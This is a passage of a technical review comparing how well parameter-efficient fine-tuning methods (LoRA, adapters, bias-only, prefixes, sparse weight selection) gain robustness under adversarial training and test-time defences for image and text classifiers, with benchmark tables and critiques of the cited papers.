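| Full fine-tuning | Random | 48.3% | 49.8% | 40.0% | 43.9% |
| Adapters | Random | 51.1% | 46.8% | 42.4% | 42.5% |
| LoRA | Random | 50.6% | 47.4% | 42.2% | 42.9% |
| Bias-only | Random | 52.5% | 48.8% | 43.7% | 44.0% |
| Prompts | Random | 51.2% | 47.2% | 43.1% | 43.1% |
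| Linear probing | Random | 44.9% | 37.8% | 37.4% | 35.4% |
| Full fine-tuning | Robust | 57.0% | 52.9% | 46.3% | 46.4% |
| Adapters | Robust | 52.4% | 46.7% | 43.3% | 42.4% |
| LoRA | Robust | 53.7% | 48.6% | 44.4% | 43.8% |
| Bias-only | Robust | 53.5% | 48.2% | 44.2% | 43.4% |

With a random head, every parameter-efficient method except linear probing beats full fine-tuning on average across all five datasets. But without Stanford Dogs, full fine-tuning has the highest average under AutoAttack and is level with bias-only tuning under PGD. With the robust head, full fine-tuning leads with or without Stanford Dogs.

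Stanford Dogs is a poor test of transfer from ImageNet because its images come from ImageNet. TensorFlow's dataset catalogue lists 12,000 training and 8,580 test images, all taken from ImageNet along with their annotations. *Towards Accurate Knowledge Transfer via Target-awareness Representation Disentanglement* (2020) calls the dataset a subset of ImageNet. *A Transfer Learning based Feature-Weak-Relevant Method for Image Clustering* (2018) counts it as part of the data used to train AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier.

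The Stanford Dogs images come from ImageNet, but some may fall outside its 1,000-class training set. There seems to be no published count of how many of the test images are in that set. If many are, the robust backbone was already trained on them and on adversarial versions of them, which would make a frozen backbone look better on this dataset than on a new task.

The CIFAR datasets have much less overlap. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018) used an automatic detector to find test images that also occur in ImageNet's training set. The detector flagged 137 of 10,000 in CIFAR-10 and 229 of 10,000 in CIFAR-100. One fine-tuned model classified 95.63% of the CIFAR-100 duplicates correctly, compared with 87.5% of the other images.

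The scores on Stanford Dogs also suggest that the best fully fine-tuned model hardly moved from its starting point, though Hua and colleagues don't report how far the weights moved. Linear probing had 91.55% clean accuracy, 73.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, and 30.9% at 8/255. Full fine-tuning from the robust head had the same three scores, and its PGD score was only 0.12 points higher. It also used a lower learning rate than on any other dataset.

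If the inference is right, full fine-tuning's large gain on Stanford Dogs comes almost entirely from the linear probe it started with. The robust head raised full fine-tuning's average AutoAttack score by 8.7 points over all five datasets, but by only 3.1 points without Stanford Dogs. On Caltech-256, LoRA and bias-only tuning with the robust head also scored nearly the same as linear probing, but full fine-tuning raised the AutoAttack score from the probe's 65.7% to 70.4%.

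### Why inherited robustness fades beyond the pretraining budget

Only on Stanford Dogs did Hua and colleagues run AutoAttack at both 4/255 and 8/255. All these models started from a random head.

| Method | AutoAttack, 4/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 42.5% | 20.1% |
| Adapters | 68.5% | 36.3% |
| LoRA | 63.3% | 32.4% |
| Bias-only | 67.3% | 35.9% |
| Prompts | 67.3% | 34.4% |
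| Linear probing | 73.5% | 30.9% |

A larger attack budget makes every model less robust, but linear probing falls from first place to fifth. Hua and colleagues suggest that linear probing falls because pretraining used a budget of 4/255. Adversarial training at that budget penalises errors on images within 4/255 of a training image. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can move an image twice that far, and pretraining did nothing to make the features stable beyond 4/255.

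Linear probing can't fix this, even when the head is trained on adversarial examples at 8/255. Adapters, LoRA and prompts can change the features, so adversarial training can extend the features' stability to larger perturbations. A direct test would compare backbones pretrained at 4/255 and 8/255 on a dataset that does not overlap with ImageNet.

PGD understates this weakness. At 8/255 on Stanford Dogs, linear probing had the highest PGD score of the six methods (45.45%), but only 30.9% under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, its score fell from 37.30% under PGD to 26.6% under AutoAttack, while full fine-tuning's fell from 59.12% to 54.9%. Linear probing's lead on Caltech-256 was also measured with PGD at 8/255. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, it scored 65.7%, slightly less than adapters, prompts and bias-only tuning, so its lead on that dataset may be due more to the choice of attack than to the model's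 robustness.

### Newer robust backbones

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) tests 40 backbones on six small image datasets. Five of the backbones are robust: two sizes of ConvNeXt (a modern convolutional network), ResNet-50, ViT-Base and DeiT-Small, a smaller transformer. The benchmark covers linear probing and full fine-tuning for 5 or 50 epochs (passes through the training data), but not LoRA, adapters or prompts. All tuning uses adversarial training at 4/255. Each backbone is tuned with both ordinary adversarial training and TRADES, which trains on clean images and penalises predictions that change under attack.

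The benchmark ranks the 80 combinations of backbone and training method by awarding points for their place in each test. Robust backbones took the top eight places in linear probing and the top four in 5-epoch tuning, but the highest-ranked robust backbone came ninth in 50-epoch tuning. The robust ViT-Base finished no higher than 23rd under any of the three procedures.

This points system can reward models that have learned nothing. In linear probing, EfficientNet-B0 with TRADES came tenth with an average accuracy of 1.8% across all tests, the same as guessing. A model that guesses still gets a few attacked images right, so it can beat an accurate model whose accuracy drops to zero under attack.

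The results are less one-sided on average accuracy, although that average mixes clean, corrupted and attacked images. The best linear probe averaged 30%, compared with 26% for the best model after 5 epochs and 66% for the best after 50 epochs. The best linear probe used a robust backbone, but the next three used standard ones.

For 50-epoch tuning, each robust backbone can be paired with a standard one that has the same architecture and was also pretrained on the 1,000-class ImageNet. With two kinds of adversarial training, this gives ten pairs. The robust backbone had the higher average in five of them. Its average was higher with both kinds of training for ResNet-50 and DeiT-Small, lower with both for ViT-Base and the smaller ConvNeXt, and higher with only one for the larger ConvNeXt, where the two averages with TRADES were 55.4% and 54.7%.

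Long adversarial training of the whole model can thus make robust pretraining unnecessary, at least at 4/255. Hua and colleagues found that robust pretraining helped full fine-tuning by 1 to 14 points, but they tested at 8/255 and used different backbones and datasets.

Standard backbones also differ in how vulnerable they are, and some of these differences survive tuning. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, compared eight ResNet-50 backbones by the share of accuracy they lost under attack on ImageNet and on new tasks. For attacks tailored to each image, the rank correlation between the ImageNet and new-task results was 0.79 with linear probing but only 0.12 with full fine-tuning. For a single perturbation applied to every image, it was 0.83 with linear probing and 0.88 with full fine-tuning, so full fine-tuning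 largely preserved the backbones' ranking on that weakness. These correlations are rough estimates because they are based on only eight backbones.

Some models can perform a new task without weight updates by using labelled examples in their input. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) analyses this case mathematically. After adversarial pretraining on a family of simple classification tasks, a transformer with fixed weights can be robust on new tasks from the same family, even when the examples in its input are clean. A transformer with standard pretraining can't reach the best possible robustness, however many tasks and examples it gets. The proof covers simplified transformers and artificial data, so it doesn't establish that large image or language models would inherit robustness from adversarial pretraining.

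## Adversarial training of a small share of an image model's weights

Most public backbones were pretrained without adversarial training, so a developer who wants a robust image classifier usually has to train it adversarially on the new task. The best methods that train about 5% of the weights come within a few percentage points of full fine-tuning in accuracy under attack, and sometimes match it. They save storage and some memory but little computing time, because most of that time goes to generating the adversarial examples.

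### Where the training time goes

Freezing weights saves little time in adversarial training because the attack steps before each weight update run through the whole network, whichever weights a method trains. The forward pass, the gradient with respect to each layer's inputs, and the gradient with respect to each layer's weights each take about the same amount of work, counted here as one unit. An attack step needs the first two. The weight update needs all three in full fine-tuning, but only the forward pass in linear probing. With $K$ attack steps, full fine-tuning therefore takes $2K+3$ units and linear probing takes $2K+1$.

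This count fits the times that Zhao and Bagchi (2025) measured in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* when they tuned Swin on Caltech-256 for 40 epochs. The measured savings below come from these times.

| Attack steps | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | Predicted saving | Measured saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 units | 1 unit | 67% | 69% |
| 1 | 5 units | 3 units | 40% | 40% |
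| 7 | 17 units | 15 units | 12% | 11% |

Without an attack, full fine-tuning took 2.3 hours and linear probing took 0.7. With seven PGD steps, they took 13.5 and 12.0 hours, so the time saved by linear probing fell from about 70% to about 11%. Adapters and BitFit saved even less (2% and 4%), because training has to backpropagate through the network to reach their earliest weights.

Published training times for LoRA conflict. *FullLoRA* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that adversarially training ViT-Base on CIFAR-10 took 8.1 hours with LoRA and 11.2 hours with full fine-tuning, a saving of 27%. For the paper's ten-step attack, the computation count predicts a saving of only 4%. The difference may be because the code also computed weight gradients at every attack step, which an attack doesn't need. In that case, the count would predict a saving of 33%.

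*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (October 2026) reports the opposite for the same architecture and dataset. Its own method trains a small share of the backbone's weights.

| Method | Peak memory | Time per step | Time for 40 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 6.55 GiB | 1.12 s | 4.9 hours |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 6.13 GiB | 1.63 s | 7.1 hours |
| Selected weights | 5.58 GiB | 1.11 s | 4.8 hours |

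Here LoRA took 46% longer per step than full fine-tuning, probably because its thin matrices stayed separate from the backbone's weights, which adds multiplications to every pass of every attack step. The weights don't change while an attack runs, so a developer could add $BA$ to $W_0$ before each attack and avoid most of the extra time.

LoRA also saved only about 0.4 GiB of memory. For each trained weight, the optimiser in this experiment keeps a gradient and a running average of past gradients. For ViT-Base's 85.2 million weights, the gradients take up 0.32 GiB and the averages another 0.32 GiB, so freezing the whole model should save at most 0.64 GiB. Most of the remaining memory holds the network's intermediate outputs, which the gradient calculation needs whichever weights are frozen. Training selected weights saved 0.97 GiB, which is more than this estimated maximum, and the paper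 doesn't explain the difference.

The memory saving grows with model size. In the paper's calculation for a transformer with 632 million weights, training only selected weights would cut the memory for weights, gradients and the Adam optimiser's two running averages from 9.4 to 4.9 GiB.

### Training with a single attack step

Using fewer attack steps saves far more time than training fewer weights. When Zhao and Bagchi replaced seven-step PGD with one-step FGSM, training took about a quarter of the time.

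Adversarial training with FGSM is known for catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to resist the single-step attack but not stronger ones, and its accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to almost zero. This happened to a ResNet-50 that Zhao and Bagchi trained from scratch at a perturbation size of 8/255.

FGSM training didn't collapse at perturbation budgets of 4/255 or 8/255 when it started from robust versions of Swin and ViT-Base, regardless of which weights were trained. In tests of larger budgets with Swin on Caltech-256, full fine-tuning began to collapse at 12/255, adapters at 16/255 and BitFit at 24/255. Linear probing stayed stable up to 32/255, the largest budget tested. The researchers' explanation is that freezing weights limits how far the features can change, which keeps the model away from solutions that work only against FGSM.

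A stable training run can still lose a lot of robustness. The next table shows the points of robust accuracy lost by training with FGSM instead of PGD, calculated from the best checkpoint of each run.

| Budget | Full fine-tuning | Adapters | BitFit | Linear probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 8/255 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 12/255 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 5.5 | not tested |
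| 16/255 | 10.0 | 10.3 | 11.2 | 3.8 |

At 16/255, BitFit lost more than full fine-tuning, although only full fine-tuning collapsed. Zhao and Bagchi found that FGSM examples become weaker relative to PGD examples as the budget grows, so a model can train smoothly on them and still learn less. Of the three parameter-efficient methods, only linear probing clearly lost less than full fine-tuning at a large budget.

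FGSM saves computation with little loss of robustness on a robust backbone at the usual perturbation budgets. With Swin, it lowered robust accuracy by an average of 0.39 points at 4/255 and 1.39 points at 8/255 across five datasets and four tuning methods, and it slightly raised clean accuracy. In AutoAttack tests on two of the datasets, the average losses were half a point or less. Zhao and Bagchi didn't tune standard backbones, so developers who start from one may not get the same benefit.

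Their PGD-trained models also add to the evidence on which weights to train. The table shows Swin's robust accuracy under ten-step PGD at 8/255. The Flowers dataset covers 102 species and has only 2,040 training images.

| Method | Caltech-256 | Stanford Dogs | Flowers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 50.24% | 24.48% | 48.43% | 60.08% | 36.17% |
| Adapters | 57.78% | 36.77% | 49.85% | 58.88% | 36.90% |
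| BitFit | 57.42% | 37.18% | 49.70% | 52.71% | 35.28% |
| Linear probing | 53.43% | 34.15% | 41.63% | 35.19% | 24.75% |

Across Swin and ViT-Base, adapters beat full fine-tuning in seven of ten comparisons, but these models started with a random head. When Zhao and Bagchi fitted the head first on Stanford Dogs, full fine-tuning rose to 36.56%, level with adapters. With FGSM in both stages, full fine-tuning reached 35.34% in 3.0 hours, while PGD training from a random head reached 24.48% in 6.6 hours. Stanford Dogs images come from ImageNet, so the earlier caveat about the dataset applies here too.

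Training for fewer epochs is another way to save time. In *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, the best model after 5 epochs of full fine-tuning had a slightly lower average accuracy than the best linear probe, and both were far behind the best model after 50 epochs. (The text puts that model's score 53% above the linear probe's, but it is more than twice as high.)

By the count above, 50 epochs of linear probing took about nine times as much computing as 5 epochs of full fine-tuning with the benchmark's ten-step attack. The result was only slightly better, so linear probing is inefficient if computing time is the constraint. It was more useful for choosing a backbone, because linear-probing scores predicted the ranking after long full fine-tuning better than 5-epoch scores did, especially with TRADES.

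### Layer normalisation and LoRA

Yuan and colleagues started from standard backbones. They compared the average size of each kind of parameter in ViT-Base after ordinary and after adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The scales and biases of layer normalisation differed most, and LoRA leaves these frozen. They therefore put a new, trainable layer normalisation in front of each pair of LoRA matrices:

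$$h = Wx + BA\left(\alpha \odot \frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} + \beta\right).$$

Here $\mu(x)$ and $\sigma(x)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of $x$, $\odot$ is entrywise multiplication, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are trainable vectors.

FullLoRA adds these modules to the attention and feed-forward layers, the classification head and the layer that turns image patches into vectors. At rank 32, it trains 4.85 million parameters, 5.7% as many as full fine-tuning. The table shows results for ViT-Base under AutoAttack at 8/255. TinyImageNet has 200 classes of shrunken ImageNet photographs, and Imagenette has ten ImageNet classes.

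| Dataset | Clean: full | Clean: LoRA | Clean: FullLoRA | Robust: full | Robust: LoRA | Robust: FullLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.8% | 84.1% | 87.2% | 48.3% | 45.1% | 47.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.0% | 63.9% | 61.2% | 27.5% | 22.5% | 25.8% |
| TinyImageNet | 44.8% | 45.1% | 45.3% | 22.1% | 18.4% | 20.8% |
| Imagenette | 93.4% | 94.0% | 93.5% | 67.6% | 60.0% | 64.0% |
| ImageNet | 73.8% | 73.8% | 74.0% | 47.4% | 42.3% | 45.2% |

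FullLoRA closes between half and two-thirds of the gap in robust accuracy between LoRA and full fine-tuning, leaving it 1.3 to 3.6 points behind full fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy is 4 points higher than full fine-tuning's, which partly hides its greater vulnerability to attack. The attack success rate is 46% for FullLoRA and 42% for full fine-tuning. Gradient masking doesn't seem to explain the ranking, because ZOO, an attack that uses no gradients, gave the same order on CIFAR-10 (61.4% for full fine-tuning, 59.5% for FullLoRA and 56.8% for LoRA).

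More than half of the gain over LoRA on CIFAR-10 came from where the modules were placed. Adding plain LoRA to the head and the patch layer raised AutoAttack accuracy from 45.13% to 46.26%, and the new normalisation raised it further to 46.94%. Training only the backbone's existing normalisation parameters left accuracy at 20.97%, so training the parameters that differed most between the two models is not enough on its own.

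Some algebra suggests why the normalisation adds so little. Writing $\hat{x}$ for the normalised input,

$$BA(\alpha \odot \hat{x} + \beta) = B\,(A\,\mathrm{diag}(\alpha))\,\hat{x} + BA\beta.$$

The product $A\,\mathrm{diag}(\alpha)$ has the same shape as $A$, so training $A$ alone could have produced it. The module therefore gains only the rescaling of its input and a constant vector, $BA\beta$. Because the rescaling depends on each input, the module also loses LoRA's useful ability to merge the update into $W$ after training.

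*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* tests this kind of LoRA again and finds little benefit over plain LoRA. Under AutoAttack, it gained 0.8 points on TinyImageNet, while four tests on the CIFAR datasets showed a gain of less than half a point or no gain.

### Choosing which layers to train

If placement matters, putting the trained weights where the backbone is most vulnerable might help more than spreading them evenly. In *Vulnerability-Aware Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Enhanced Adversarial Robustness*, Acharya, Zhu and colleagues use gradients to score how vulnerable each layer and component is to attack. They test two methods: LoRA High, which concentrates LoRA in the most vulnerable layers, and another that uses LoRA in the attention parts and adapters in the feed-forward parts. Both beat evenly spread methods after adversarial training on four image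 datasets. The evidence is weak, because the abstract gives no figures and doesn't compare either method with full fine-tuning, and they withdrew the paper from ICLR 2026.

Two papers from 2025 select existing layers rather than relying on small added modules. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness with CLAT* picks the layers that mostly learn fragile features, trains only those and updates the selection during training. It reports gains of more than 2% in both clean and robust accuracy over existing adversarial training methods. *SAFER* (Gopal, 2025) picks the layers most prone to overfitting during adversarial training and also applies the idea to LoRA. Both papers treat freezing as a way to prevent overfitting, which would help even a developer with plenty of memory.

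### Choosing individual weights

The sparse method makes the same kind of choice for single weights:

1. Train the model adversarially for one epoch and add up the size of each weight's gradient.
2. Rank the weights in the attention and feed-forward matrices by this total.
3. Select the top 5% and freeze all the others.
4. Train adversarially for 40 epochs, updating only the selected weights.

In symbols, the score of weight $\theta_i$ is its average absolute gradient on adversarial examples,

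$$s_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\left|\nabla_{\theta_i} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\right|\,\right].$$

The method adds nothing to the network. Each training step takes as long as in full fine-tuning because the method computes gradients for the frozen weights and then discards them.

The motivation for training only a small share of the weights is that gradients are unevenly distributed. During adversarial training of ViT-Base on CIFAR-10, 5% of the weights received 67.7% of the total gradient. The share was 62% on CIFAR-100, 64% on TinyImageNet and 43% in a ResNet-50. The paper infers that robustness depends on a small part of the network, but it gives no comparable figure for ordinary training, so the unevenness could be a general feature of these networks rather than specific to adversarial training.

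The next table compares the three tuning methods, all starting from standard ImageNet backbones and tested at 8/255.

| Model and dataset | PGD-20: full | PGD-20: LoRA | PGD-20: sparse | AutoAttack: full | AutoAttack: LoRA | AutoAttack: sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, CIFAR-10 | 43.6% | 41.6% | 44.4% | 41.2% | 38.6% | 41.6% |
| ViT-Base, CIFAR-100 | 24.4% | 22.3% | 24.8% | 22.6% | 19.8% | 21.8% |
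| ViT-Base, TinyImageNet | 18.6% | 6.7% | 18.0% | 14.9% | 4.9% | 14.3% |
| ViT-Small, CIFAR-10 | 42.6% | 38.5% | 41.5% | 40.5% | 35.0% | 38.5% |
| Swin, CIFAR-10 | 39.0% | 33.4% | 37.1% | 35.9% | 29.9% | 33.2% |

The sparse method beats LoRA under both attacks in every row, while training fewer weights. It even works with far fewer. On ViT-Base and CIFAR-10, training 1% of the weights gave 40.8% under AutoAttack, and training 7% gave 41.7%. (The "5%" is loose. The paper counts 3.1 million trained weights in ViT-Base, or 3.6%, although the matrices it searches contain nearly all of the model's weights.)

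The claim that the sparse method matches or surpasses full fine-tuning is less well supported. The text describes a gap of about 1% under attack and 2.5% in clean accuracy on ViT-Small and Swin. In the results for these models, the sparse method trails full fine-tuning by 1.1 to 2.7 points under the four attacks tested. Its clean accuracy is 5.0 points lower on ViT-Small (78.1% against 83.1%) and 4.6 points lower on Swin (67.4% against 72.0%). The 2.5-point gap in clean accuracy is the result for ViT-Base.

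The results also depend on the training objective. With TRADES on ViT-Base, the sparse method scored slightly higher than full fine-tuning under PGD and slightly lower under AutoAttack. With MART, which gives extra weight to images that the model misclassifies, the sparse method reached 40.5% under AutoAttack, while full fine-tuning reached 44.7%, the highest AutoAttack score in the paper.

That model was still less robust than Yuan and colleagues' fully tuned ViT-Base, which kept 48.3% on the same dataset and at the same budget with plain adversarial training. The two groups' models already differed before adversarial training, with clean accuracies of 96.3% and 98.7%. But Yuan and colleagues' result is 7 points above the table's 41.2% for full fine-tuning, so the sparse method's half-point lead over the table's figure is little evidence of how robust full fine-tuning can make a model.

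The sparse method's advantage was clearer on unfamiliar images. On CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set for the same ten classes, accuracy under PGD was 28.2% for the sparse method, 27.1% for LoRA and 25.1% for full fine-tuning. LoRA also did better than full fine-tuning on three other shifted datasets, and much worse only on corrupted TinyImageNet images. Full fine-tuning's robustness may therefore be more specific to images like those it trained on, which fits the idea that training fewer weights reduces overfitting.

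### Are the selected weights special?

To test whether the selected weights matter, the paper sets them to zero in a fully tuned ViT-Base and measures accuracy again without retraining.

| Weights set to zero | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 43.6% |
| Random 5% | 81.8% | 39.5% |
| Top 5% by adversarial gradient | 29.8% | 3.7% |
| Random 10% | 66.5% | 32.2% |
| Top 10% by adversarial gradient | 24.4% | 4.8% |

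The selected weights are clearly important, but setting them to zero can't show that they are important for robustness in particular. A network that gets only 30% of clean images right is badly damaged, and most of its remaining correct answers are probably correct by such a narrow margin that a small perturbation can change them. Setting a weight to zero also removes the effect of pretraining. Resetting the selected weights to their pretrained values would be a better test, because it would undo only what adversarial training changed.

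The paper also trains models that update other selections of 5%, keeping the schedule and all other settings the same.

| How the trained weights were chosen | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 52.3% | 11.9% |
| Largest pretrained weights | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Largest gradients on clean images | 54.3% | 25.4% |
| Largest gradients on adversarial images | 82.6% | 44.4% |

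Selecting weights by adversarial gradients gives 19 points more robust accuracy than selecting them by clean gradients. The two selections share 31% of their weights, while selections made with four different attacks overlap by 83% to 92%. The paper concludes that the weights it selects are specific to robustness.

Differences in gradient size offer a simpler explanation for at least part of the difference. The optimiser, stochastic gradient descent, moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. The top 5% of weights receive 67.7% of the total gradient, so their average gradient is about 13.5 times the average over the whole network. At the same learning rate, randomly selected weights move far more slowly, and the other selections probably do too. The very low *clean* accuracy of the models trained with these selections suggests that they had not finished learning the task. A fair comparison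 would choose a learning rate for each selection separately, or use an optimiser such as Adam that evens out differences in gradient size.

The top-scoring weights also change during training. When the paper recalculated the scores, the new top 5% shared 96% of its weights with the original after one epoch and 56% after ten. The method still works with the original selection, perhaps because the weights that stay in the top 5% provide most of the benefit. The paper didn't test reselecting weights during training, as *CLAT* does with layers.

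### Why LoRA trails full fine-tuning

On standard backbones, adversarially tuned LoRA is consistently less robust than full adversarial fine-tuning. *Hyper adversarial tuning for boosting adversarial robustness* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also describes LoRA as struggling to match it. The low rank, the learning rate and the backbone could each be responsible.

*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* attributes LoRA's weaker results to the low rank of its updates. A sparse update can have full rank even when it changes very few weights. For example, changing only the 768 diagonal entries of a 768 by 768 matrix, 0.13% of its weights, can produce a full-rank update, while LoRA set to rank 32 can't produce an update of higher rank. The sparse method succeeds with fewer weights than LoRA, so the number of weights doesn't explain LoRA's weaker results, but that doesn't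 establish that low rank is the cause.

The paper's other evidence comes from DoRA, a variant of LoRA that separates a weight matrix into directions and lengths and applies the low-rank update only to the directions. DoRA reached 40.3% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, between LoRA (38.6%) and the sparse method (41.6%). The paper takes the remaining gap as a sign that low rank is the limitation, but the result fits several explanations. DoRA closed two-thirds of LoRA's gap to full fine-tuning with the same rank for its directions. Its separate lengths also rescale whole columns of the matrix, so its total update need not have low rank.

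When Yuan and colleagues raised FullLoRA's rank from 8 to 32 on CIFAR-10, AutoAttack accuracy rose from 45.1% to 46.9%, so a very low rank reduces robustness somewhat. Doubling the rank to 64 raised accuracy only to 47.1%, which closed little of the remaining gap to full fine-tuning, at 48.3%.

The learning rate could matter more than it does in full fine-tuning because of how LoRA starts. Let $G$ be the gradient with respect to the full matrix $W$ and $\eta$ the learning rate. With $B = 0$, the first step leaves $A$ unchanged and sets $B$ to $-\eta GA^\top$, if one leaves out LoRA's constant scaling factor. The change to the weights is therefore

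$$\Delta W = BA = -\eta\, G A^\top A,$$

compared with $-\eta G$ in full fine-tuning. Multiplying by $A^\top A$ keeps only the part of the gradient that lies in $r$ directions, 32 out of 768 here, and shrinks it further if the entries of $A$ are small. LoRA therefore needs a higher learning rate to move the weights equally far. Yuan and colleagues used 5 for LoRA and 0.1 for full fine-tuning. The sparse paper gives a single rate, 0.04, for all its models. If that includes LoRA, its rate was 125 times lower than theirs.

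A comparison of the two papers only partly supports this explanation. The table shows how many percentage points lower AutoAttack accuracy is with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. Both papers used ViT-Base, rank 32 and 40 epochs.

| Dataset | Yuan and colleagues | Sparse fine-tuning paper |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5.0 | 2.8 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.7 | 10.0 |

The deficit is larger in the second column only on TinyImageNet. If a low rate were the main cause, it should be larger in that column on every dataset. The sparse paper attributes LoRA's failure on TinyImageNet to the distance between the new task and the pretraining data. That is unlikely, because TinyImageNet's photographs come from ImageNet, so they are closer to the pretraining data than CIFAR's. LoRA also didn't fail in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, which used larger images. The training settings or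 the image size are more likely causes than the task.

The backbone is the best-supported explanation for LoRA's lower robustness. When Hua and colleagues replaced a standard Swin with a robust one, LoRA's gap to full fine-tuning under PGD on CIFAR-10 shrank from 4.1 to 2.2 points, and on Caltech-256 LoRA moved slightly ahead. A robust backbone already has many of the features that LoRA would otherwise have to learn through a small update. But LoRA's training on Caltech-256 had failed with the standard backbone, so the size of the backbone's effect on that dataset is unknown. An experiment to separate the effects of backbone, rank and learning rate would need to vary the rank on both kinds of backbone and tune the learning rate for each combination.

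## Adversarial training and other defences for parameter-efficient text models

Adversarial training makes a prefix-tuned text model harder to fool, but in a direct comparison on GPT-2 it helped full fine-tuning much more. Other defences exploit the small number of trained parameters, for example by adjusting them for each input. Some score higher than adversarially trained, fully fine-tuned models, though mostly in tests that are easier to withstand than an attack aimed at the defended model.

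### Perturbing embeddings or editing words

Because words are discrete, adversarial training on text takes one of two forms. Developers can perturb the word embeddings, which lets them use gradients to guide the search but produces vectors that usually match no real word. Alternatively, they can run a text attack during training, which produces realistic edits but requires trying many of them for each sentence.

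Yang and Liu (2022), in *On Robust Prefix-Tuning for Text Classification*, tried both on prefix-tuning. The embedding version solves

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\|r\|_2 \le \epsilon} L(\mathrm{emb}(x)+r,\, y;\, \theta)\right],$$

where $r$ is the perturbation and $\theta$ contains only the prefix. They approximated the inner maximisation with ten PGD steps, where Raman and colleagues had used a single step.

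The model was GPT-2 medium, with 345 million weights. On SST-2, 100 epochs took about 6 GPU-hours with ordinary prefix-tuning and 30 with perturbed embeddings. Running a text attack on every batch took between 79 and 476 hours, depending on the attack. On two larger datasets, perturbing embeddings made each epoch more than 11 times as long.

Training a prefix on PWWS attacks was slower than training it on perturbed embeddings, but gave more robustness. The PWWS-trained prefix kept 56.6% accuracy under PWWS, compared with 30.5% for the other prefix, and also did better under three other attacks, though its clean accuracy was 2.5 points lower. Long training seemed to overfit the prefix to PWWS. Between epochs 20 and 100, its accuracy under PWWS rose from 48.1% to 56.6%, while its accuracy under VIPER, which swaps letters for similar-looking ones, fell from 42.1% to 23.0%.

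### Adversarially trained prefixes and full models

Yang and Liu also fully fine-tuned GPT-2 on SST-2, with and without perturbed embeddings. The table includes two further attacks. SCPN paraphrases the whole sentence, and the universal trigger attack puts the same three words, such as "lifts mates who", in front of every input. The last two rows add a test-time defence, explained below.

| Method | Clean | PWWS | VIPER | SCPN | TextBugger | Triggers |
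|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 93.7% | 24.8% | 4.6% | 30.2% | 17.7% | 23.9% |
| Full, adversarial training | 93.6% | 48.4% | 33.4% | 48.3% | 44.6% | 14.2% |
| Prefix | 92.5% | 16.6% | 1.9% | 31.6% | 8.8% | 5.1% |
| Prefix, adversarial training | 93.7% | 30.5% | 8.2% | 33.1% | 27.5% | 9.0% |
| Prefix, test-time defence | 92.6% | 50.4% | 44.7% | 58.5% | 46.7% | 85.7% |
| Prefix, both | 93.8% | 57.6% | 43.6% | 60.7% | 57.2% | 91.1% |

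Without any defence, the prefix was less robust than full fine-tuning under every attack except SCPN. Adversarial training widened the gap, raising average accuracy over the four attacks that alter the sentence itself by 24 points for full fine-tuning and 10 for the prefix. Stopping prefix training after 20 epochs raised the prefix's average from 24.8% to 30.0%, still well below the fully fine-tuned model's 43.7%, and lowered its clean accuracy to 89.5%.

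Yang and Liu suggest that so few parameters are hard to optimise, and another of their experiments supports this. When they trained the prefix with a penalty for predictions that change under perturbation, as TRADES does for images, clean accuracy stayed at zero for the first 15 epochs with a small penalty and for all 20 epochs with a larger one.

This comparison shows which tuned model is more robust, but only for one dataset, one backbone and a short prefix of ten vectors per layer. The prefix takes 2 MB of storage, compared with 725 MB for the full model. LoRA and adapters usually train more parameters and might lose less robustness.

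### An extra prefix at test time

The test-time defence leaves the trained prefix alone and adds a second one, which it optimises afresh for each batch of inputs:

1. Run the model on training examples that it classifies correctly, and record each layer's activations at the position where it produces its answer.
2. For each layer $j$, use principal component analysis to find the main directions in which these activations vary. Let $Q^{(j)}$ be the projection onto those directions.
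3. When a test batch arrives, tune the extra prefix $\psi$ for five or ten steps so that the batch's activations $H^{(j)}$ lie closer to the recorded ones:

$$\min_{\psi} \sum_j \left\|H^{(j)}(I - Q^{(j)})\right\|_2.$$

The third step needs no labels. The matrix $I - Q^{(j)}$ keeps only the part of an activation that lies outside the usual directions, and the extra prefix is meant to shrink that part. Yang and Liu found it was enough to do this in the lowest 3 of the 24 layers. Testing took three to nine times as long as usual, which is still very little compared with the time adversarial training takes.

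With this defence, even the ordinarily trained prefix scored higher than the adversarially trained full model under all five attacks. But under the four sentence-altering attacks, the defended prefix averaged only 50.1% on SST-2, which has two classes, so random guessing would score 50% whatever the attacker did. The defence clearly stops these attacks from forcing wrong answers, but the scores don't show that it recovers the right ones. Similarly, on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs in three classes, it scored 34% to 43% under these attacks, where guessing would score 33%. The defence does recover correct answers against triggers, scoring 85.7% on SST-2 and 71.0% on SNLI.

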